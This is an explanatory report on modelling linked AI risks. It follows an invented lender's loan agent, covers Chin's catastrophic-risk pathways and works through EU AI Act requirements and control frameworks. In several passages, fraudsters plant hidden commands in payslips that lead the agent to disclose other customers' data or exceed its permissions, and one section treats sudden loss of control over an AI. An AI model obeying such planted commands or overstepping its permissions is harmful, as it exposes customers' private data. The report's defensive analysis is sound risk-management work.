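The contributions add up to 11.0%. R3 was the least likely of the three risks on the flat list, at 2%, but with the links it is more likely than R4.

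Applying the noisy-OR rule directly to the overall probabilities of R2 and R4, without the table, gives 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.30) × (1 − 0.0975 × 0.40) = 11.5%. This is too high because it treats the two risks as independent. R2 often leads to R4, so they occur together in 5.75% of years, whereas independence would imply only 0.20 × 0.0975 = 1.95%. Underestimating this overlap spreads the same number of occurrences over more years, so at least one of the two risks appears to be present in 27.8% of years, when the true figure is 24%. The error is small here, but it grows with stronger links and longer chains.

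The calculation is most useful for comparing actions. If better screening halves R2 to 10%, the probability of R3 falls to about 7.5%. (R3 has a probability of 39.3% in years with R2 and 3.96% in years without it, and 0.10 × 39.3% + 0.90 × 3.96% = 7.5%.) If the head of customer data instead eliminated every cause of leaks within her own department, the stand-alone probability of R3 would drop from 2% to zero, but its overall probability would still be 9.2%. The head of information security can therefore protect best against R3, but does not own that risk and might not mention it in a budget request.

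Fang and Marle add that a firm can act on the link between two risks without acting on the risks themselves. The lender might clear the agent's working memory between applicants, so that the agent has less to disclose if it follows a hidden command. If this halves the strength of the link from R2 to R3, the probability of R3 falls to 8.4%, even if fraudsters plant commands as often as before.

### Common causes

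The lender's agent and several of the register's entries depend on one company's model. A fault in that model could therefore lead to a common-cause failure, in which a single fault produces several failures that otherwise have no effect on one another. The lender should record the model as a separate point in the register, with an arrow to each entry that depends on it. An arrow from R1 to R2 would be wrong because unfair scores do not make anyone hide commands in a payslip, and a lender that believed the arrow might expect fairer scores to reduce fraud.

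In a second invented example, R1 has a 10% chance of occurring in a year and R2 has a 20% chance. If they are independent, both occur in 2% of years. But suppose the supplier releases a faulty update in one year out of ten. In those years the chance of R1 is 55% and that of R2 is 65%, and in other years they are 5% and 15%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, so neither entry would change. But the chance of both in one year is now 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 4.25%, more than double the original 2%. The lender needs to know this when it decides how much money and how many staff to keep ready for a bad year.

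Common causes can also weaken a control. The earlier estimate of 21% for R2 assumed that wording that got past the screening would fool the agent half the time. If the screening software runs on the same model as the agent, wording that fools one will probably fool the other. Raising that rate from 50% to 80% would bring the estimate to about 34%. The lender might do better with a simpler filter that compares a document's visible text with the text a computer extracts from it, because it would not share the model's weaknesses.

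An organisation can start looking for shared causes in its supplier contracts, but these may not cover its suppliers' own suppliers. Two AI products from different vendors may run on the same model or in the same data centre. A lender that buys a second agent as a backup should check for this before it counts the two as independent.

### Pathways to catastrophic harm

The lender links separate entries, but the same approach can trace the steps within one large risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, sudden loss of control over an AI system, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of one scenario that connects them.

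In the biological scenario, the hazard is an AI tool for designing biological agents. Somebody builds and releases the tool, and a malicious actor uses it to design, produce and spread a pathogen. Drawing these steps as a chain helps to sort the possible controls. Developers can act near the start by limiting the tool's capabilities, and health authorities can act near the end by reducing the severity of a pandemic. In the gradual scenario, general-purpose AI displaces people from paid work until many can no longer meet their basic needs. Few people would want to remove this hazard, since society wants capable AI for other reasons, so most controls have to come later in the chain.

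Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether it comes from one agent or many. Another dimension, whether the risk is linear, matters a great deal for any map of links. In a linear risk, one step leads to the next, as in the biological scenario. In a non-linear risk, small failures amplify one another, and a disaster can follow even though every component seems to work as intended. Chin compares this to the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when one large sell order and the reactions of high-speed trading programs erased almost $1 trillion in market value before prices recovered, all within half an hour. For such cases, Chin points to techniques like Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how control over a whole system can fail without a broken part. A list of entries joined by arrows could easily miss a crash of this kind,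 because nobody would have entered the ordinary behaviour of a trading program as a risk.

The flowcharts are qualitative, and Chin assigns no probability or severity to any of the six risks. Each flowchart covers only one scenario out of many, and the one for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. The paper is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the six risks or estimating how much a control would reduce one of them.

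Chin also analyses the six risks separately, while acknowledging that in reality they are interconnected. Some of the links appear in the paper. It lists more international conflict among the consequences of a cyber attack, and the hazard in its geopolitical pathway is a destabilised international environment. The AI in its fictional scenario makes biological weapons, which is also how the first pathway ends. A register of catastrophic risks could start with these links, but its compilers would have to find their own evidence for how strong the links are.

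### Where the numbers come from

The least reliable part of any calculation like the lender's is the estimate of how strongly the risks are linked. Fang and Marle estimated the links for a musical in Paris, a project with 20 recorded risks, by asking which cause in each pair mattered more for a given risk. They turned the comparisons into numbers with the analytic hierarchy process, a standard method for combining such judgements. One result was a 32.7% probability that poor stage, lighting and sound design would lead to the cancellation or delay of the first performance. Such comparisons are unlikely to justify three digits of precision. A more basic problem is that someone can be sure that one cause matters three times as much as another without knowing how often either has any effect.

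For software, a firm can often test the strength of a link instead of guessing it. The lender could set up a copy of its system with invented customers, upload 200 payslips containing hidden commands that the agent is known to obey, and count how many lead to a disclosure. If 60 do, the strength of the link from R2 to R3 is about 0.30, at least for commands like those in the test, though real fraudsters may write more effective ones.

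Where testing is impossible, staff can use ranges again. Suppose they estimate the link from R2 to R4 at 0.10 to 0.40, the one from R2 to R3 at 0.15 to 0.45, and the one from R4 to R3 at 0.20 to 0.60. The probability of R3 is then between 6.2% and 16.0%. This range is wide, but even its low end is three times the 2% on the flat list. The case for better screening also remains strong, because halving the probability of R2 reduces that of R3 by about a quarter with the lowest link estimates and about a third with the highest.

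A sensitivity test varies one input at a time to find which inputs affect the result most. This test starts from the original figures and halves each input in turn.

| Input that the lender halves | Resulting probability of R3 (originally 11.0%) |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of R2 | 7.5% |
| Strength of R2 → R3 | 8.4% |
| Strength of R4 → R3 | 9.5% |
| Stand-alone probability of R4 | 10.1% |
| Stand-alone probability of R3 | 10.1% |
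| Strength of R2 → R4 | 10.4% |

The lender should spend its testing time on R2 and the direct link from R2 to R3, and can leave the link from R2 to R4 as a rough guess. Fang and Marle also ran a sensitivity test with optimistic, likely and pessimistic values. The risk of a low budget ranked above the risk of unsuitable ticket prices on the likely values, but other values could reverse the order. However, Fang and Marle varied only the stand-alone probabilities and kept the link strengths fixed, although experts had guessed those too.

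The rule for combining causes is as open to doubt as the strengths. The lender's agent can normally open only the current applicant's file, so a hidden command may not be able to expose anyone else's data unless the agent also exceeds its permissions. R3 would then need both R2 and R4. If its probability is 58.8% when both happen and 2% otherwise, its overall probability is 5.3%, less than half the noisy-OR result. A Bayesian network can represent this because staff can enter any probabilities in the four rows for R3, but they have to know how the system works to choose them. The noisy-OR rule also cannot represent a risk that makes another less likely. For instance, a serious leak might lead the lender to switch off the agent, which would end R1 while it stayed off.

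Staff can also count the same cause twice. Fang and Marle convert the project's existing likelihood ratings into stand-alone probabilities and then add the links. If the raters had already considered knock-on effects, the model counts those effects again. This weakens one of the paper's main findings, that the conventional method underestimated the probability of many risks. The links can only add to a probability, so they will always produce higher figures, and Fang and Marle compared theirs with the original ratings, not with what later went wrong in the production. The lender can reduce this problem by asking staff how likely R3 would be in a year without R2 or R4.

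### Loops and the number of links

Risks in organisations often form loops. Fang and Marle describe a delay that raises costs, which causes technical problems, which lengthen the delay. The lender's risks could form a loop too. Leaked payslips would help fraudsters produce more convincing documents, so R3 would make R2 more likely. The case-by-case calculation cannot handle this loop, because it needs the probability of R2 before it can calculate that of R3.

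Fang and colleagues deal with loops by adding up the effects round by round. If *s* is the list of stand-alone probabilities and *A* is the matrix of link strengths, the direct effects are *As*, the two-step effects are *A*²*s*, and so on. Adding all of these to *s* gives (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*s*, where *I* is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. On the lender's original figures, this gives 10% for R4 and 12% for R3, slightly more than the noisy-OR rule does. The results are higher because they are, strictly, expected numbers of occurrences, so a year with two leaks counts twice.

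Adding a link of 0.10 from R3 back to R2 raises R2 from 20% to 21.25%, R3 to 12.5% and R4 to 10.3%. The loop adds little because each round is only 4% as large as the one before. Stronger loops can break the method by making the total grow without limit. If three risks each trigger the other two with a strength of 0.6, for example, each round is 1.2 times as large as the one before. Fang and colleagues note that the rounds usually shrink toward zero, since every strength is below 1, but a firm should check this for its own matrix. They also assume that link strengths stay constant throughout a project, which would be wrong for an agent whose model changes every few months.

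A dynamic Bayesian network avoids the loop by giving each risk a separate node for each period. A leak in March raises the likelihood of fraud in April, which raises the likelihood of leaks in May, so the arrows only run forward in time. Duan favours this kind of network in *Dynamic risk assessment of international engineering projects from the life cycle perspective* because static methods cannot capture how risks evolve. The network can also use the time lags in the register, but it is larger than a static one and requires more numbers to be estimated.

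Even without loops, a register can have too many possible links to assess. Each of *n* risks could affect the *n* − 1 others, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links. The lender's five entries have 20, the Paris musical's 20 risks have 380, and a register with 100 entries has 9,900. Assessing 9,900 links at five minutes each would take 825 hours. A Bayesian network adds to the work, because a risk with ten causes needs a table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. Fang and Marle consider such networks impractical for large registers because they require so much data. The noisy-OR rule replaces the 1,024-row table with eleven numbers: ten link strengths and a stand-alone probability.

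Most pairs of risks have no link worth recording. The lender found three causal links out of a possible 20. A larger firm can ask each risk owner for the two or three likeliest causes and consequences of their entry, run the mismatch check on the answers, and estimate strengths only for the links that remain. This is much quicker than going through every pair, but people tend to name causes they already know about, so they are most likely to miss links between departments that never speak to each other. The calculation also treats a blank cell as a strength of zero, whether staff looked for a link and found none or never considered the pair. The lender should mark those two cases differently and examine the unconsidered pairs first after an unexpected incident.

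## Turning a law into duties that can be linked

So far, the lender has linked risks only to other risks. To link R1 to the EU AI Act, the lender first has to divide the Act into pieces small enough for a person to check one at a time. A link to the Act as a whole would be too broad to check, because the Act contains dozens of duties that apply to different parties and start on different dates, and a firm can meet one duty while breaching another.

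The Act's rules for high-risk systems matter most for the loan agent. The Act bans a few uses of AI, places extensive requirements on high-risk uses, and places few or no requirements on most others. A system is generally high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III. That list includes assessing creditworthiness, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

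Human review of refusals probably doesn't take the agent off the list. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes draft European Commission guidance on tools that employers use to select and manage staff. Under this guidance, whether a tool is high-risk depends mainly on how much it influences a decision, so it may be high-risk even if a person formally decides. The same reasoning seems to apply to loans.

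### From legal prose to 87 requirements

Articles 8 to 15 set out the high-risk requirements in continuous prose. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, divides these articles into separate requirements by fixed rules. Its model of a requirement comes from an engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, and has five parts: a subject who must act, a modal verb such as "shall", an action, a condition under which the duty holds, and a constraint on how to carry out the action.

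They started with the smallest numbered unit, such as Article 9(5)(a). Points in a legal list often lack a subject or modal verb, so the team took these from the sentence that opens the list. They then split units that contain several blocks of text separated by blank lines, such as Article 15(5), which has three. Finally, they split any block that had more than one modal verb. For example, they split Article 9(6) in two because one sentence requires the testing of high-risk systems and the next states what the testing must ensure.

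This procedure gave 111 candidates. The team then applied four exclusions in order.

| What the team removed | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8, which only tells firms to meet the articles after it | 4 | 107 |
| Permissions, which use the verb "may" | 7 | 100 |
| Statements whose subject is the Commission, an official assessment body or part of the Act itself | 6 | 94 |
| Sentences that only introduce the requirements after them | 7 | 87 |

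Almost all of these rules depend on layout or wording, so two people applying them to the same text should get much the same 87 requirements. The lender's lawyers could also try the method on a national lending law.

However, a rule based on wording can discard something useful. The last sentence of Article 10(3), on data quality, provides that a firm "may" meet the standard with a combination of data sets. The second exclusion removes that sentence, although it would let the lender keep its present loan files and add others from rural customers. The lender should record a permission like this as a note on the duty it relaxes.

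### What the requirements address

The team next sorted the 87 requirements by whether they address a risk source specific to AI, an organisational process or a document. Article 10(3) addresses an AI risk source, because poor training data can make a system fail. Article 9(1) addresses a process, because it requires a risk management system, which firms in any industry might need. Article 13(3)(a) addresses a document, because it requires the instructions for use to include the provider's contact details.

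Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified every requirement independently. They had first practised on 21 of the 87 and revised the instructions until they agreed well enough. A rater could add a second category where one was not sufficient. Each rater also stated a confidence of low, medium or high for every label, and the team converted these to weights of 0.33, 0.66 and 1:

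score of a category = sum of the confidence weights of the raters who chose it

The category with the highest score won, and the raters settled ties by discussion. These weights can produce odd results. If three raters choose "process" with low confidence and the fourth chooses "AI risk source" with high confidence, "AI risk source" wins by 1.00 to 0.99.

| Article | Requirements | AI risk source | Process | Document |
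|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10: Data and data governance | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **87** | **27 (31%)** | **40 (46%)** | **20 (23%)** |

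The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.69 overall, 0.73 for documents, 0.66 for processes and 0.61 for AI risk sources, which only just reaches the conventional threshold for substantial agreement. One pair of raters scored only 0.46 for AI risk sources on a similar statistic for pairs. The final 87 requirements included the 21 used for practice, which the raters had already discussed, so these figures may be slightly too high.

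Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that all four raters came from one institution. Their agreement shows that they applied the instructions consistently, but lawyers might still classify the requirements differently. At least one rater saw an AI risk source in 44 of the 87 requirements, so counting all 44 would have raised the share from 31% to 51%.

### Why only a minority address AI risk sources

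The rest of the text also deals with AI risks, despite the low share. All 18 requirements in Article 9 count as process duties, yet the article obliges a provider to identify and address every known and foreseeable risk that its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. The legislature left providers to work out what those risks are, so the other articles mention only some of them.

The share also reflects how the drafters arranged the text. Article 13 contributes 14 document requirements largely because it lists the contents of the instructions point by point. Each requirement counts once, so the duty to give contact details counts as much as the duty to use good data. The lender should still expect most of its links from these articles to lead to procedures and files, since 60 of the 87 requirements call for one or the other.

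The raters had also noted the risk source they saw in each requirement. Two researchers merged these 107 notes into a list of 40 AI risk sources, each with a reference to its article. Seventeen concern data, such as inaccurate labels. Thirteen concern how people and the system interact, including automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The other ten are technical, such as an attacker tampering with training data.

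The list is a useful index, but the lender should read the clauses too. The list traces "insufficiently representative data" only to Article 10(2)(d), although the phrase "sufficiently representative" appears in Article 10(3). Article 10(4) requires data sets to take account of the geographical setting where a firm will use the system, which the lender's mostly urban test data failed to do. The list places that clause under "inappropriate data preparation". Someone who searched the list for the risk source behind R1 could easily miss Articles 10(3) and 10(4).

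Others have read the same law differently. Schnitzer and colleagues found no explicit requirement on distribution shift, where the cases a system handles come to differ from those it learned from. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's duties under eleven headings with specific checks for each, including a check for such shifts under Article 15.

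When the service opened to rural customers, the lender's agent faced a distribution shift, which only the second mapping would link to a duty. The mappings differ because Schnitzer and colleagues kept only risk sources they could trace directly to the law's wording, while Buscemi and colleagues also accepted requirements they could reasonably derive from it. The lender's register should therefore mark each duty as stated or inferred, so that nobody presents an inference to a regulator as the text of the law.

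The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law published in July that amends the AI Act, briefly summarises the risks that the high-risk requirements address. The summary is in a recital, which explains the law's purpose but imposes no duties. It mentions bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Most of these have close counterparts among the 40 risk sources. Unpredictable behaviour does not, and Schnitzer and colleagues say the requirements do not explicitly address the related problem of emergent behaviour.

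### One clause as a register record

The third paragraph of *Article 10* of the Act has three sentences. The first requires the data sets for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The second requires them to have suitable statistical properties, including for the people on whom the firm intends to use the system. The third allows firms to combine data sets.

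The rules of Schnitzer and colleagues turn this paragraph into two requirements, but the first still contains four properties. The lender's loan files could be relevant and error-free but not representative, so the lender needs a record for each property. The record for representativeness might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | EU AI Act, Article 10(3), first sentence; stated in the text |
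| Addressee | The provider of the system, here the lender |
| Condition | The system is high-risk, and its developers trained a model with data |
| Action | Use data sets that are sufficiently representative for assessing loan applicants |
| Related permission | Several data sets may meet the standard together |
| Evidence | Comparison of the loan files with current applicants by region, type of work and protected group |
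| Date | 2 December 2027, with an exception for systems already in service |
| Penalty | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

The grammatical subject of the sentence is "data sets", so the reader has to find the addressee elsewhere. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. A provider is a firm that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

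The lender is a deployer, and very probably also the provider, because it tuned the model for loan decisions and put the resulting system into service. Its lawyers should settle this first, since otherwise the lender might wait for the model company to correct loan files that only the lender holds. The lender will still need help with the underlying model, and the amended Article 25 requires a provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs.

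The law sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so the lender has to choose one for the evidence field. It might require each region's share of the loan files to be at least half its share of current applicants. It should record that threshold as its own decision and give its reasons. Article 11 requires a provider's technical documentation to demonstrate that the system complies, so a statement that staff reviewed the data is unlikely to be enough on its own.

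Buscemi and colleagues distinguish checks of a firm's procedures from tests of how a system performs, and the evidence field should do the same. Five of the seven checks they propose for robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are procedural, such as confirming that a person can override the system. So the lender would have to add its own test of how many wrong refusals its reviewers catch.

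The penalty in the table is the lower ceiling that Article 99(4) sets for breaches of a provider's duties. Summaries of the Act often quote a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover, but that ceiling is for prohibited practices.

### Three dates and a status

A law can be in force before anyone has to follow a particular part of it, and a duty can apply before an authority can punish a breach. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Legal 500 reports that the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but that the Commission has had the power to fine them only since 2 August 2026. A register with a single "effective date" would not show that, for a year, the lender's model supplier had duties that the Commission could not enforce with a fine.

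The dates can also change. Schnitzer and colleagues, whose paper reflects the law as it stood in May 2026, give 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. The Omnibus replaced these dates with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old dates.

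The Omnibus also deleted Article 10(5), on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, and moved its content to a new Article 4a. It left Article 10(3) unchanged. Three of the 40 risk sources in Schnitzer and colleagues' list cite Article 10(5), which no longer exists.

The duty to promote AI literacy has applied since February 2025 but is now weaker. Firms must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. In November 2026, Legal 500 still described the duty as a requirement to ensure adequate literacy, so the lender should check the current text of the law before relying on a summary. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows additions in green and deletions in red.

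"Status" can refer to the law, to whether a duty covers a particular system, or to what the firm has done about that duty. The lender can avoid confusion by giving each meaning its own field.

| Status field | Possible values | Article 10(3) and the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Proposed, adopted, in force, repealed | In force |
| Applies from | A date | 2 December 2027 |
| Breach punishable from | A date | 2 December 2027 |
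| Covers this system | Yes, no, conditional | Conditional on a significant design change |
| Compliance | Not assessed, unmet, partly met, met | Unmet: too few rural loan files |
| Version and last check | The amended text, and a date | Text of July 2026; checked in November 2026 |

The "conditional" value comes from Article 111(2). When a firm puts a high-risk system into service before the date the new rules apply, the Act covers that system only if its design changes significantly from that date on. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.) The lender's agent is already running, so the duty might not cover it in December 2027.

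Article 111(2) doesn't define how large a change must be to count as significant. The supplier updates the underlying model every few months, and a regulator could decide that a major update changes the design of the loan agent. The lender would be unwise to rely on the exception, so it should record each model update, note whether the design changed, and prepare for December 2027.

### R1 while the new duties wait

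The lender already has several legal duties on unfair refusals, but a manager who sees "AI Act: postponed" beside R1 may conclude that it has none. Under the amended Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, except through specific provisions such as the one on bias testing. Bans on discrimination also apply independently of the Act.

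| Duty relevant to R1 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Representative data (AI Act, Article 10) | From 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | From 2 December 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (AI Act, Article 50) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Limits on decisions made solely by automated means (GDPR, Article 22) | Applies |
| No discrimination by sex or ethnic origin in access to services (EU directives and national law) | Applies |

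Suppose the lender drops human review of refusals to save money, reasoning that the Act's oversight duty has not started. The agent's refusals would then be solely automated. Article 22 of the GDPR generally allows such decisions, when their effects are this serious, only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the applicant can still ask for a person to intervene. Dropping human review could therefore breach the GDPR even before the Act's oversight duty starts.

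Seasonal work is not a protected characteristic under discrimination law, so a refusal caused by uneven summer income may be unfair but lawful. But if most of the seasonal workers the agent refuses belong to one ethnic group, the refusals could be indirect discrimination. The lender can't find this out from data on income and region alone.

Article 4a lets deployers and providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The lender would first have to show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. It would also have to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The article does not require the lender to test for bias. The extraction rules would keep the conditions, which use "shall", but discard the permission, even though it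 determines whether the lender can lawfully measure R1.

The register should also record who supervises each duty. Legal 500 reports that in Germany, for example, the financial regulator BaFin is responsible for AI systems connected with regulated financial services. Under the amended Article 77, a public body that enforces equal-treatment law can obtain AI Act documents through the supervising authority if it needs them for its work. The lender should therefore expect an equality body, as well as the financial regulator, to read its evidence on Article 10(3).

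### Harmonised standards

A technical standard could supply the detail that "sufficiently representative" lacks. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requested and later listed in the EU's Official Journal. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that high-risk systems that conform to such a standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A firm that uses another method has to show compliance without that presumption.

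In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards on high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The legislature postponed the high-risk duties partly because of this delay.

In July 2026, the two bodies announced the first of these standards, EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. It became applicable as a harmonised standard only on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The register should therefore distinguish published standards from harmonised ones.

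EN 18286 can help the lender show that it manages quality systematically, but it creates no presumption that the lender's loan files are representative. As of October 2026, European Parliament Research lists the remaining standards as under development. The standard most closely related to risk registers, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was a draft open for comment in May. For Article 10(3), the lender can enter "none harmonised yet" and keep its own threshold for now.

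The lender can't wait for the missing standards, because the legislature chose fixed dates for the duties and did not make them depend on the standards. The Commission must also publish guidance on how providers should monitor systems after release, but its deadline is 2 September 2027, only three months before the lender's duties begin. The extraction rules would discard this duty because it falls on the Commission. The lender should still put the date in its calendar, since it may then have to revise its monitoring plan quickly.

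### Two American statutes

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of the most capable AI models, whereas the EU's high-risk duty in Article 10(3) depends on what a system is for. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits required by SB 315 begin in 2028.

The European lender has no duties under either statute, but its model supplier may. If so, the lender can record those duties, name the supplier as the addressee, and leave its own compliance field blank. An audit under SB 315 might eventually provide evidence about the model that R1, R2 and R4 all depend on.

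## Joining duties, controls and risks

The lender now has a file of legal duties and a register of risks. If it only linked each duty to the risks it concerns, the links would not show what the lender actually does. A link from human oversight to R1 would be correct but nearly useless, because it would remain even after the lender stopped reviewing refusals.

Most mapping methods link a legal duty to a risk through a control, which records what staff and software do every day. If a lender's control is a review of credit refusals, a lawyer can check whether the review meets the law, and a credit analyst can check how many wrong refusals it misses. They may reach different conclusions, which a direct link between duty and risk would hide. One control can also serve several duties, so the lender has to run it and collect the evidence only once.

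Some duties don't fit this pattern because they require a result. Under a ban on discrimination, a lender with an excellent review process still breaks the law if its refusals discriminate. The lender should link such a ban directly to R1 and note that the harm may itself be a breach.

### A small matrix example

The first table covers three duties from the AI Act and three of the lender's controls. A 1 means that the control helps to fulfil the duty.

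| Duty | Human review | Input filtering with limited permissions | Record-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Documentation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second table, a 1 means that the control makes the risk less likely or less harmful.

| Control | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input filtering with limited permissions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
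| Record-keeping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lender multiplies the first table by the second to connect duties to risks. For each cell of the resulting table, it multiplies the numbers in the duty's row of the first table by the matching numbers in the risk's column of the second, then adds the products. For cybersecurity and R3, that is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

| Duty | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 |
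|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Documentation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The documentation row is empty because record-keeping lowers no risk by itself. Logging a wrong refusal, for example, doesn't get the applicant a loan. The duty still binds the lender, so it should stay in the register even without a linked risk. Records also help other controls work, since a reviewer who can open the stored payslip will catch more mistakes than one who sees only the agent's summary. The lender can record this in a third table that shows which controls support others. Documentation then links to R1 indirectly, through record-keeping and then human review. This link should stay separate from the direct ones, because records don't reduce the risk unless a reviewer opens them.

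The R5 column is empty because none of the three controls acts on R5. If the lender started to watch for sudden regional falls in approvals and agreed to warn the financial regulator about them, R5 would have a control, but its column in the product would stay empty because none of the three duties requires that control. An empty column can therefore mean either that the lender has no control for that risk or that it has one that no duty on the list requires, and only the second table shows which is true.

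The numbers in the product count controls and do not measure their strength. If the lender entered filtering and permissions as two controls that both act on R2, the cell for cybersecurity and R2 would rise from 1 to 2, even though nothing at the lender had changed.

A filled cell also does not mean that the lender has done enough. Schnitzer and colleagues divide the human oversight article into 12 requirements, and a review of refusals may meet only some of them. The control may also fail in practice. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to estimate whether a violent partner will attack the same victim again. Officers could raise the system's score, but an external audit found that in most cases they trusted it despite warning signs. A register would have shown a 1 for human oversight,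 even though a victim whose score was too low could still go without protection.

### The Unified Control Framework

Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, build the same structure for a whole company. All three work at Credo AI, which develops software for AI governance. Their framework has three parts:

- a risk taxonomy of 50 scenarios in 15 types, which draws mainly on the MIT, IBM and NIST lists;
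- a library of policy requirements, each a duty in simplified language with a citation to the law;
- a library of 42 controls, with links to both.

The team first wrote at least one control for every risk scenario, which produced more than 100. Many overlapped, especially those on documentation, testing and monitoring, so the team merged them into 41. On average, each of the 41 acts on 4.1 scenarios. A programme of adversarial testing, in which staff attack the system to find its weaknesses, acts on eight. A 42nd control came later, from the test on Colorado law.

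Merging leaves the controls rather abstract, so each one needs a set of concrete tasks for a particular system and law, which the team calls a configuration. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 maps to a general control on fairness testing. The law also requires calculating disparate impact, which compares outcomes between groups, so that calculation becomes a task in the configuration. When staff complete the tasks, the results serve as evidence.

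The framework links controls to policy requirements and to risks, with a different standard of proof for each. For a policy requirement, the team looked for the smallest set of controls that would satisfy it and specified how to configure them. For a risk, the team assumed only that the control has a more than negligible effect, without considering any particular use. The lender could give its lawyers the first kind of link as a draft. It could use the second kind only as a guide to where to look, and Eisenberg and colleagues call the lack of any measure of risk reduction a critical limitation.

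In this framework, the documentation row would not be empty, because the taxonomy counts an opaque system as a risk in its own right. It also counts failure to comply with regulations as a risk. If the lender copied that non-compliance entry into its matrix, every duty would connect to at least one risk and no duty's row would be empty, but applicants would be no safer. R5 would remain empty because none of the 50 scenarios concerns interactions between different firms' agents.

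The framework's main selling point, that it saves work, applies more to running the controls than to mapping them. Comparing the 87 high-risk requirements of the AI Act directly with 50 risk scenarios would take 4,350 comparisons. Comparing both sets with 42 controls instead takes 5,754 (87 × 42 + 42 × 50). With the same controls and scenarios, this method needs fewer comparisons only when a firm has more than about 260 duties. The larger saving comes afterwards, when a firm can use one set of documents or one round of tests for several laws.

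### The test on the Colorado AI Act

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the framework on the Colorado AI Act of 2024, a state law on high-risk AI systems. They turned the Act into twelve policy requirements, eight for deployers and four for developers, and matched them to controls by hand. Only a deployer's duty to disclose discrimination it discovers in its system had no match. The library had controls for incidents involving harmful content or privacy, but none for incidents in general, so the team added one. The results section reports that 13 of 14 requirements had a match, but the paper lists only twelve requirements, which makes the score 11 of 12.

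This is some evidence that a library of controls built from risks can supply most of what a law requires, and it shows how a new law can expose a gap. However, the twelve requirements use only ten of the 42 controls, so the other 32 remain untested against legal requirements. The team that wrote the controls also judged the matches, and broad controls are easy to match. The team's interviews to check the framework were mostly with colleagues. No outside assessor judged whether a firm with these ten controls would have complied, and the team warns that using the framework does not guarantee compliance.

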